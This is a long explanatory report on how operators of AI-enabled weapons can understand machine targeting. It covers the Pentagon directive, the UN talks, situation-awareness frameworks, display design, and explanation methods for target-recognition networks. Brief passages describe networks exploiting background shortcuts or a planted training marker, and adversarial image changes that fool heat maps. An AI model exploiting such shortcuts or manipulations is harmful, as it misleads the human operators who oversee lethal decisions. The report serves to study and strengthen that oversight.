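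An explanation matters more when no relevant test results exist, because the operator then has little else to rely on. It also helps reviewers and investigators, who have time to study it. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. A decision to use a nuclear weapon, he suggests, might require absolute confidence. He also doubts that a strict rule would hold, since a state fighting for survival will pursue any technology that seems to offer a significant advantage.

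### What military policies require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains the most concrete wording on what operators see. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. When the first version appeared in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Pentagon listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks.

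The directive's current text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September. The new rules were still unpublished later that month, according to a *Washington Post* article cited in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), and no replacement appears to have been published since.

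Other policies cover more systems in vaguer terms. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2020, applies to AI generally, including decision-support software that is separate from any weapon. NATO included "explainability and traceability" among the principles in its 2021 AI strategy. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, to put its own principles into practice, including one called "understanding".

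| Policy | What it requires | Whom it binds | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An interface that trained operators readily understand, with status feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The US Department of Defense, for weapon systems | Whether trained operators read the display correctly, notice a fault and switch the function off in time |
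| Pentagon "traceable" principle (2020) | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation; methods and data sources are auditable | The US Department of Defense, for AI generally | Whether records of the data, design and methods exist and an auditor can follow them |
| NATO "explainability and traceability" (2021) | AI applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Allies, as a political commitment | Very little, until a member state or NATO body defines the terms |
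| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, with the means of understanding built into the design | The Ministry of Defence and its personnel | Whether the design includes such means, and whether users can correctly state what an output implies |

These policies are not treaties, and the institutions that wrote them can change them. The American and British rules still bind the people working under them, who can face consequences for ignoring an order or a mandatory policy. Outsiders have much less power to check whether the rules are followed. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied Directive 3000.09 and to which weapons.

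The three broader policies rely heavily on the word "appropriate" or a variant of it. Directive 3000.09 also uses it in requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Salmanowitz observed in 2018 that it was unclear how much judgement this meant in a given situation. A programme office can make the term testable by adding a task, a time and a pass mark. For example, it could require that 19 out of 20 trained operators notice within five seconds that the system has lost its infrared camera. The directive establishes what such a test should cover but does not set the pass mark.

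### The UN talks in Geneva

An international rule on operators' understanding would probably come from the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. A December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), provides that states "should" supply understandable human-machine interfaces, guidance for personnel, and training in that guidance and in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Campaigners wanted firmer wording. Article 36, a British campaign group, complained that an earlier draft did not require users to adequately understand the system. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked negotiators to delete a phrase that presented the draft's measures on human control as additional to states' legal obligations.

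At the final expert session, which began on 31 August, delegates argued over a paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Russia's delegate objecting that the concepts remained unclear and that his country could not easily accept them without definitions. Pakistan's delegate later gave each term a separate purpose, saying that people can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if it is predictable, and that this judgement is meaningful only if the weapon is reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently. The delegate added that investigating an attack and holding an individual accountable require traceability and explainability. Another delegate proposed a more modest standard, that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human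 judgement and ensure lawful effects.

Russia's point about definitions was reasonable, because engineers use "explainability" to mean several different things. But the Pakistani delegate then gave a workable account of what each term was for, and negotiators could have based definitions on it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after heavy cuts. Yu relays the *Washington Post*'s account, based on three anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours removing language, including requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner and that people review targets selected by AI before an attack. Taken literally, the review requirement would have ruled out all autonomous weapons, which may explain some of the resistance. The *Post* also noted that the deleted clauses resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own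 directive. Neither government responded to the newspaper. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that Human Rights Watch separately accused both countries of weakening the text.

The press accounts do not list the clauses on interfaces and training among the deletions. During the final session, Stop Killer Robots was still urging delegates to keep the provisions on users' "functional understanding". Even if those provisions survived, losing "predictable and reliable" would matter, because training can teach operators what to expect from a weapon only if it behaves consistently. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the adopted report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots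 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

The parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate one within a year. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. Since the new mandate also requires consensus, any party can block the return of the deleted wording.

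## Working out what an operator needs to know, and when

Military policies require operators to understand their systems "appropriately", but nobody can test whether they do until someone lists what a particular operator needs to understand. Human-factors researchers build this list by starting with the operator's decisions and working back to the information each one requires, rather than starting with the data the software already produces.

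Suppose a warship is patrolling a coast with busy civil air traffic. Its air-defence system detects an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, flying towards the ship at 8 nautical miles a minute. The system labels the aircraft hostile and recommends engaging it. The officer in charge has to approve or reject this before the aircraft comes within 16 nautical miles, which leaves

(40 − 16) ÷ 8 = 3 minutes.

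The numbers are fictional, but the captain of the USS Vincennes had less than four minutes.

### From decisions to information

Mica Endsley's method for this work is called goal-directed task analysis. Its steps run in a fixed order.

1. Analysts interview experienced people and list the goals of the job, then the decisions that each goal involves. The ship's officer wants to protect the ship and to avoid shooting down a civil or friendly aircraft. Both goals bear on the decision to approve the engagement.
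2. The analysts write down the questions that each decision raises. The officer needs to know what the aircraft is, whether it is attacking, what else it could be, and how long the decision can wait.
3. For each question, they list the information that would answer it, at all three levels of situation awareness. To judge whether the aircraft could be an airliner, the officer has to perceive its height, course and transponder reply, understand how well these fit a flight along a nearby air route, and project where an airliner would be a minute from now.
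4. They take the result back to the experts, fill the gaps, and repeat this until the experts broadly agree.

Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001), in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, applied the method to infantry fighting in towns. They interviewed six serving and retired officers for about two hours each, left at least a week between interview days to look for gaps, and revised their diagram of goals over three rounds. One branch runs from the goal of avoiding detection to the question of what the enemy's most dangerous move would be, and then to the terrain and the enemy's observation posts. Their final list of information also covers civilians, including how close they are to places such as a church or school.

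Experts tend to generalise when they describe their own work. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, therefore replayed real incidents to the eight controllers they interviewed and checked the results against videotapes of simulated traffic. Their list of what controllers need to know includes each aircraft's reported identity, position and altitude, and how accurate each of these is. Analysts working on the ship's system could replay the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to officers in the same way, since an officer who has only seen the system work correctly may not think to ask how it fails.

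Both teams recorded what people would ideally like to know, without ranking it or considering which equipment would supply it. They left out fixed knowledge such as procedures. Because the analysis ignores the equipment, it stays valid when the equipment changes, but it misses questions that the equipment creates. For example, the Patriot crews who shot down the American F/A-18 apparently needed to know that their system was in automatic mode, which a list drawn up without reference to any machine would not have included.

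A study of naval officers gives some idea of how to rank the items. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises research with US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence at sea for an average of three and a half years. The researchers identified 18 cues that participants used to judge an aircraft, though a typical participant used between six and 13. They weighted the cues by how often and how early participants consulted them. The six most important, in order, were where the aircraft came from, its transponder mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an air route, and its radar signature.

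The same research showed a problem with relying on habit. Participants formed an early idea of the kind of aircraft and then checked the cues against it. Conflicting data could change how threatening they thought the aircraft was, but the researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different idea of what it was. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit their first idea.

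If a system first shows an officer the label "hostile", the officer may accept it and never ask what else the detected object could be. The display therefore needs to include that question from the start. Liebhaber and Feher's similar recommendations include showing the evidence for and against an assessment, letting operators compare alternative hypotheses, and providing raw data for verification.

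### What the machine should disclose about itself

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's levels into a list of what an automated agent should reveal to its operator. The paper's SAT model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, has three levels of its own.

- *Level 1* is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The ship's system would show that it is tracking the aircraft, has labelled it hostile and proposes to fire if the officer approves.
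- *Level 2* is the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. The display would show that the aircraft is heading for the ship and has not answered a transponder query, and that a friendly helicopter limits when the ship can fire.
- *Level 3* is what the agent expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. The display would show when the aircraft will reach the 16-mile limit and how likely an interception is.

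Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information that an operator may not always need together. They suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. That seems reasonable for a robot choosing a route, but it would be dangerous on the ship, because "engage, interception likely" leaves out everything the officer could use to judge whether the aircraft is hostile.

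Chen and colleagues also describe a robot for infantry squads that would tell soldiers which information it lacks. The ship's display needs something similar, since "no transponder reply" could mean that the aircraft stayed silent or that the ship queried a different aircraft by mistake.

They also point out that an operator can correctly reject a machine's advice but replace it with something equally wrong. The ship's officer might rightly doubt the label "hostile" but mistake an airliner for a friendly fighter, and so fail to warn it on the civil distress frequency. To prevent this, the display has to help the officer both question the label and find the right alternative.

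*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) deals with alternatives more directly. Its framework also has three levels, defined by the questions a user might ask.

- *Level 1* answers "what?" It covers the system's inputs and outputs, such as the radar track and the label.
- *Level 2* answers "why?" for one particular decision. Sanneman and Shah adopt the view that people who ask why usually have another outcome in mind, called a foil. The officer's real question is then "why hostile and not an airliner?", and a list of reasons for "hostile" answers only half of it. Speed, for example, helps little if an airliner could be flying just as fast.
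- *Level 3* answers "what next?" and "what if?" The officer can start from a different outcome and ask what would produce it, or start from a change and ask what the system would do. In the first case the answer might be that a civil transponder reply would change the label to "unknown". In the second, the officer might learn that the label would stay "hostile" even if the aircraft turned away, which is a good reason to distrust it.

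Telling the operator what would change an aircraft's label also shows how strong the case for that label is. If flying 10 knots slower would be enough to change the label from "hostile", the case for "hostile" is weak. The same information would help an enemy pilot pass for an airliner, so the navy would have to protect it.

Both frameworks are meant to match the operator's trust to the system's real abilities, which sometimes means lowering that trust, and both include a warning that extra information can overload people. Sanneman and Shah describe SAT as centred on the agent, and observe that a designer who follows it may show a particular person more than they need. SAT also omits "what if?" questions and gives less attention than SAFE-AI to the inputs and features behind a learned classifier's output. SAFE-AI starts with each user's tasks, and Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed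 task analysis to find out what those tasks require. They deliberately leave aside the form of the display, which Chen and colleagues discuss at length.

SAFE-AI also covers only the part of situation awareness that concerns the AI's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for weapons, because truthful answers at all three levels can still rest on a stale database entry like the one for the school in Minab. Neither framework's levels explicitly require the source and date of each input, so a designer has to add them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires each threat estimate to come with a chain of evidence that the operator can trace to the data sources and use to accept or reject the estimate.

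A designer then has to find out whether the chosen model can supply the answers. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) treats this as matching the explanations an application requires with those a machine-learning technique can provide. If the ship's classifier cannot reliably answer "why not an airliner?", a plausible answer that does not reflect how the classifier works would be worse than none. The navy can instead choose a different classifier, get the answer from an independent source such as flight schedules, or restrict where the officer may use the system.

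### The officer's needs from planning to review

An officer needs different information at different times, and much of it is useless if it comes late. Chen and colleagues draw on earlier work that divides the basis for trusting a machine into its purpose, process and performance. An officer can learn most of this before sailing, including whether the designers had crowded civil airspace in mind, which rules or data produce the label "hostile", and how often the system has mislabelled airliners.

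| When | The officer's question | Information that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Where can I rely on this system? | The uses its designers intended and its legal reviewers approved; error rates in similar airspace; aircraft it tends to confuse |
| Before the mission | What am I allowed to do, and what will the system do without me? | Rules of engagement; operating modes; how to stop an attack |
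| Before approval | What is it, and what does the system propose? | The label; the aircraft's position and recent changes in height, speed and course; the current mode |
| Before approval | Why hostile and not an airliner? | Evidence for and against both, with the source and time of each item; anything missing |
| Before approval | What would change the label? | The smallest realistic changes that would alter it, and which of them the crew can check |
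| Before approval | How long can I wait? | Time left to decide; checks that the crew can finish before then |
| During the engagement | Is this still the right aircraft, and can I still stop? | New or conflicting evidence; any change of label or track number; time left to abort |
| Afterwards | What did the system know, and what did it show me? | A time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, displays and commands; the software version |
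| Afterwards | Would it make the same mistake again? | The results of rerunning the recorded case with one input changed at a time |

Other people on the ship need other versions of the table. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a planetary rover, whose engineer needs to know about its battery and whose scientist about the rocks it finds. On the warship, the person who identifies aircraft needs the raw transponder data, while the captain may need only the label, its closest rival and the main conflict between them. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, put operators of advanced military systems in a separate class from ordinary users because their technical skill lets them use more detailed information, although it does not give them more time to read it.

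### Time as a design limit

The officer can't spend all three minutes reading the screen. If the crew needs 60 seconds to warn the aircraft by radio and wait for an answer, and 30 seconds to give and carry out an order, 90 seconds remain for judging the label. At 10 seconds per check, the officer could check the six most important cues in 60 seconds. Checking all 18 would take 180 seconds, twice the time available. These figures are assumptions too, and a real programme would measure them with trained crews, but designers can use the calculation to see whether a proposed display is usable before building it.

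To save time, a system can keep its main display simple and let operators call up explanations when they want them, a design that Kong and colleagues list as one option. Endsley and Rodgers illustrate its weakness with a near-collision between two airliners. The controller knew that the aircraft might come into conflict but stopped monitoring them after becoming absorbed in secondary tasks. One pilot's last-minute manoeuvre avoided the collision but injured 24 people. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that people need at least some awareness of the less important items, or they will not notice when one becomes important. On the ship, supporting detail can sit behind a button, but evidence that contradicts the label should appear automatically.

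The machine can also do some of the calculations for the operator. An officer could estimate the time remaining from speed and distance, but a countdown saves effort and avoids arithmetic mistakes. Sanneman and Shah note that getting from a "why?" answer to a "what if?" answer often takes calculations that users cannot do in the time they have.

They also distinguish the burden of a single explanation from the total burden of all the explanations a person receives over a period. The total matters more for targeting staff, who may face hundreds of recommendations a day. At the pace of the Iran war's first day, one person reviewing 1,000 targets around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. This calculation does not describe any real process, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, cites an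 exercise series in which a targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty reviewers who divided the 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes per target. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At that pace, a single round-the-clock reviewer would have 173 to 288 seconds per target.

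The calculation is more useful when it starts from the time a proper review takes. Suppose tests show that an analyst needs 10 minutes to read an account properly and check its sources. Reviewing a thousand targets then takes about 167 hours, or 14 analysts working 12 hours each without a break. A headquarters with only five analysts can review about 360 targets a day to that standard. A commander who wants more has to find more reviewers, start earlier or accept weaker checks, and should at least know which of these is happening.

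### Choosing how much to show

Designers usually settle the amount of detail by judgement and trial. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to make the choice mathematical. They borrowed a method from information theory that looks for the shortened description Z that will

maximise I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z).

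The terms have the following meanings.

- X is the full detail available.
- Z is the shortened account that the person sees.
- Y is what the person needs to work out.
- I(Y;Z) is the *informativeness* of the account, meaning how much it reveals about Y. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.
- I(X;Z) is the *complexity* of the account, meaning how many bits of the full detail it retains.
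- β is the price of complexity. A higher β favours a shorter account.

For example, suppose the ship's radar sorts the aircraft's vertical speed into eight equally likely values, four for climbing and four for descending, with two steep and two gentle in each group. Suppose also that the officer needs to know only whether vertical speed counts for or against the label "hostile", and that climbing counts against it. With β set at 0.2, four possible displays score as follows.

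| Display | Informativeness (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 1 | 3 | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 |
| An arrow pointing up or down | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 |
| "Steep" or "gentle", without the direction | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrow is the best choice, and the one that might have helped the crew of the USS Vincennes. "Steep" or "gentle" is just as short but gives the officer no useful information, so brevity alone is a poor goal. If β were above 1, the best choice would be to show nothing, which may be right for a minor cue during an attack.

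The method is useful only if bits correspond to people's understanding or workload. Sanneman and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, each with 45 participants in the final analysis. Participants saw simplified maps of what an automated agent valued in a grid or a set of colours. They then ranked features by their value to the agent, planned a path on its behalf and rated their own workload. The researchers measured *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting the agent's values from the simplified map, instead of informativeness.

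Participants ranked the features less accurately as distortion rose, and the correlation was significant in all four tasks (between −0.40 and −0.97). Workload rose with complexity in every task, but the correlation was significant in only one (0.53, against 0.18 to 0.24 in the others), although pooling the tasks within each experiment gave a significant effect. In the colour experiment, lower distortion did not reliably help people plan a better path, possibly because the map was separate from the grid where they planned. Participants had no time limit, and the only penalty for a mistake was a missed bonus.

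These results are too limited to set β for a warship. Sanneman and colleagues suggest deciding how much workload is acceptable, finding the complexity that produces it, and choosing the account with the least distortion at that complexity. This procedure is still sensible, but a navy would have to measure the workload in a simulator, with real crews doing other tasks under time pressure.

The designer must also choose Y in the formula, and a bad choice could do harm. In the experiments, Y was what the agent valued, so a good account conveyed the agent's own view. If the designer of the ship's display made Y the system's label, the method would favour whatever conveyed "hostile" most efficiently, and it could drop evidence that the aircraft was an airliner as unnecessary detail. Y should be whether the label is correct, the question identified in the task analysis. The designer then needs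 cases with known answers, including enough airliners that looked like attackers.

Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that informativeness also does not measure how much worse some errors are than others. Distortion can measure this if the designer gives each kind of error a weight. For the ship, that means deciding how to weigh the passengers of an airliner against the crew, and the navy should make that decision openly before it is built into the display software.

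## Explaining why a machine identified a target and how sure it is

Suppose a drone's camera watches a road, and a neural network sorts the vehicles into rocket launchers, civilian trucks and buses. An operator who asks why the system labelled a vehicle a rocket launcher may want to know what in the image produced the label, how likely the label is to be right, or how old the information behind it is. Each question needs a different display, and an operator can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

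### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the launcher score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, so the SmoothGrad method averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works with larger areas.

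1. The network processes the image. Its last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of position, produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid shows where a certain pattern appears.
2. The software calculates how strongly each grid affects the launcher score and uses this as the grid's weight.
3. It adds up the weighted grids and discards any negative values.
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it over the picture in colour.

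On the map, a red patch behind the truck's cab means only that this area raised the "launcher" score. The operator might conclude that the network has recognised launch tubes, but a tarpaulin or a shadow could have produced the same patch. The map also leaves out whatever counted against "launcher", because the software discards negative values. Most software scales the colours so that the most influential area is red even if its influence was small, which can make weak evidence look strong.

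Networks that recognise military vehicles often rely on the background around the vehicle. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using MSTAR, a standard public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A network trained on the full images was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, which removed the vehicle, and trained the network again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, although guessing would give 10%. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network that scored 96.8% in familiar surroundings fell to 22.8% in new ones. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8% in the new surroundings, so the background had reduced accuracy there.

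A heat map can reveal such a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to rely on a marker planted in its training images. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on the marker in every marked test image, and on the same spot in 92% of images without the marker. A tester who knew about the marker would understand this at once, but an operator would see colour over an empty piece of road and might not know why.

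### Heat maps that ignore the model

If a heat map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn any real connection between images and labels. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps for the altered networks as for a working one.

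The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. An operator who saw the truck's outline highlighted would probably find it convincing, but would see much the same picture if the network were broken.

Recent work has found the same problem in other methods. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of plant disease detection, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the network's final classifier was randomised, and 0.81 after the next block was randomised too. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking of the pixels. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 at the first step. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and found that maps from the SplitLRP method stayed almost identical, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00. It also notes that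 other researchers have found important shortcomings in tests that randomise a network from the top down, so a single failure is not conclusive.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but points out that a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. Grad-CAM illustrates this. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps for two networks that looked for defects in wafers highlighted different regions, and those regions hardly depended on which wafer was in the picture.

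A more direct test is to cover the highlighted pixels and check whether the score falls. But covering them creates an image unlike any the network has seen, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result depends on how large the covered pieces are and what replaces them. It also cites research showing that changes too small for a person to see can alter an image's heat map, which an enemy might exploit.

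### LIME and SHAP

Some methods need no access to the inside of the network. They change the input and record how the output changes, so an armed force could apply them to a model whose supplier keeps its inner workings secret.

LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes perhaps a thousand copies with random patches greyed out, runs each copy through the network, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the launcher score from which patches were visible. The operator sees the patches with the largest weights. Because the copies are random, a second run can highlight different patches, and Puscas notes that LIME has sometimes been unreliable. A weighted sum also handles combinations badly. If the network responds only when both a long tube and a heavy chassis are visible, no single weight can represent this.

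LIME's maps can look better than they are. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared explanation methods on photographs of everyday objects. On one network, LIME's brightest point fell on the object in 97% of images, against 81% for a version of a method called LRP, so an operator judging by eye would probably have chosen LIME. But the LRP version did better when the researchers altered the pixels that each method ranked as important (12.43 against 16.66, where lower is better).

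SHAP divides the score among the parts of the input, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among people who worked together. Suppose the launcher score is 0 when the image is blank, 60 with the vehicle alone, 20 with the background alone and 100 with both. The vehicle adds 60 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, and SHAP takes the average:

vehicle = (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70

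background = (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30.

With more parts, the software averages over every possible order, or over a sample of orders when there are too many to calculate.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to the MSTAR radar images, dividing them into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. Across eight networks with accuracies of 93% to 98%, the background's share of the influence ranged from 27% to 50%. It was highest in the most accurate network, where the vehicle's share was only 27%. Three percentages are much easier to read than a heat map, and a background share of one half is a clear warning to whoever decides where to use the system.

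The percentages depend on what the software puts in place of a part of the image it removes. In a radar image, a black patch looks like a shadow, so blacking out the vehicle adds false evidence. Li and colleagues used faint random noise to avoid this. An operator who sees only the final percentages cannot tell which choice the designers made.

### Similar examples and named concepts

A system can also show the operator earlier images that resemble the new one. The network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the software finds the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. The operator might see the truck beside four past images, three labelled "launcher" and one "civilian truck". This is easy to understand, and it lets the operator judge the resemblance by looking at the images.

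The software chooses the "closest" examples by the network's own measure, so if the network relies on the background, it may return four vehicles on the same kind of ground. The stored labels can also be wrong, and if the library does not contain the right kind of vehicle, the operator sees the nearest wrong ones. A better display would always include the closest example from the most likely rival category and let the operator compare the two.

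Concept-based explanations use ideas that a person would recognise. In a method called TCAV, analysts collect pictures that show a concept, such as launch tubes, and others that do not. They run both sets through the network and find the direction in its internal values that best separates them. Then they check whether moving a launcher image's values slightly in that direction raises the launcher score. If this happens for 90 of 100 launcher images, launch tubes probably matter to how the network recognises launchers. The 90% is the share of launcher images whose score rose, but an operator who reads "launch tubes: 90%" could easily think that the truck in view probably has launch tubes.

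In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the American arms company Raytheon review these methods for target recognition. They argue that operators prefer concepts to highlighted pixels, but that the people who choose the concepts may choose the wrong ones. For example, TCAV would miss a network's reliance on the type of ground if nobody thought to test for it. ACE finds concepts automatically by grouping pieces of images that the network treats alike, and StylEx generates altered images to show which changes would lead to a different label. Neither method guarantees that a person will understand the result.

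The Raytheon team also built a prototype. They trained a network to count the engines of aircraft in satellite images, as a stand-in for an opaque model, and applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the resulting maps highlighted sensible areas (the wings, tail and engines), but others highlighted a single wing, or the edge of the image with almost no overlap with the aircraft. A similar network that counted tail fins did not seem to work properly. The team left out their results for military aircraft because the data contained very few of them, and they reported no trial with operators.

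A more basic problem with a stand-in is that its heat map explains only the stand-in's own output. Two networks can both output "two engines" for different reasons, so the operator would need evidence that the two models produce the same outputs for the same reasons. That evidence is hard to get when one of the models is opaque.

Identifications from radar images are even harder to explain, because the images don't look like photographs. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) finds that explanations for radar recognition still do not match the features specific to radar, and proposes a network designed to use those features from the start.

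### The US Navy's list of evidence

An operator can also judge a label by checking the evidence for it, without an explanation of how the software works. In the 1990s, the US Navy developed displays that show such evidence under a programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), which it set up after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype.

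Its "basis for assessment" panel let an officer select an aircraft and see the evidence for and against its current assessment as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. The panel also listed missing evidence and the assumptions the officer had to make to accept the assessment. For example, treating the aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and the officer could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The officer could also switch to another assessment and see how well the same data fitted it. Other panels plotted the aircraft's past movements and showed with an arrow whether it was climbing or descending.

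Eight teams of experienced officers tested an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team handled two peacekeeping scenarios with only its usual displays and two with the prototype as well. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle stages, although there was no difference late in the scenario. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The number of contacts they warned did not change.

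These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the list of evidence contributed, because the researchers could not test the panels separately. The officers spent most of their time on the panels they could read quickly. They rated the list as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, though that rating is their opinion, not a count of mistakes avoided. Another panel used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched templates of known threats. The Navy's designers dropped it because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

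A modern version could list a neural network's label as one item, with the network's error rate in similar conditions. The designers would have to avoid counting evidence twice. If the network has already used the aircraft's speed to produce the label, showing "label: hostile" and "speed: high" as separate items makes the evidence that the aircraft is hostile look stronger than it is.

### What "87%" means

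Many systems show a percentage beside the label. Puscas gives the example of "87% probability that X is a legitimate target" and asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should show the certainty or the uncertainty.

The answers depend on where the number comes from. A typical network gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the raw scores are 3.0 for launcher, 0.7 for civilian truck and 0 for bus, the launcher's share is

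e³·⁰ ÷ (e³·⁰ + e⁰·⁷ + e⁰) = 20.1 ÷ 23.1 = 87%.

The network scores the vehicle 87% for "launcher", 9% for "civilian truck" and 4% for "bus". The vehicle is a crane, but the network has no label for cranes or for "something else", so it has to divide the whole 100% among three wrong answers. It also has no label for "legitimate target", which is a legal judgement about how the vehicle is being used. The screen can truthfully show at most an 87% score for "launcher".

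Even that score is not the chance that this truck is a launcher, because the chance also depends on how rare launchers are, as with the Patriot alarms. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass, 20 of them military. The system flags 19 of the military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

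Suppose a system classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian vehicles correctly, and 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. The system would flag 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones as targets, so only 28% of its flags would be right. An operator who approved an attack on every flagged vehicle would hit those 49 civilian ones. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same system would flag 475 of them and 25 civilian ones, and 95% of its flags would be right.

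The same correction applies to the 87% score. Suppose the network learned from equal numbers of launchers and civilian vehicles, and its scores were accurate for such a mixture. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher would then be 0.87 to 0.13. On a road where 20 vehicles are launchers and 980 are civilian, the odds become

(0.87 ÷ 0.13) × (20 ÷ 980) = 0.137,

which is a probability of 0.137 ÷ 1.137, or about 12%.

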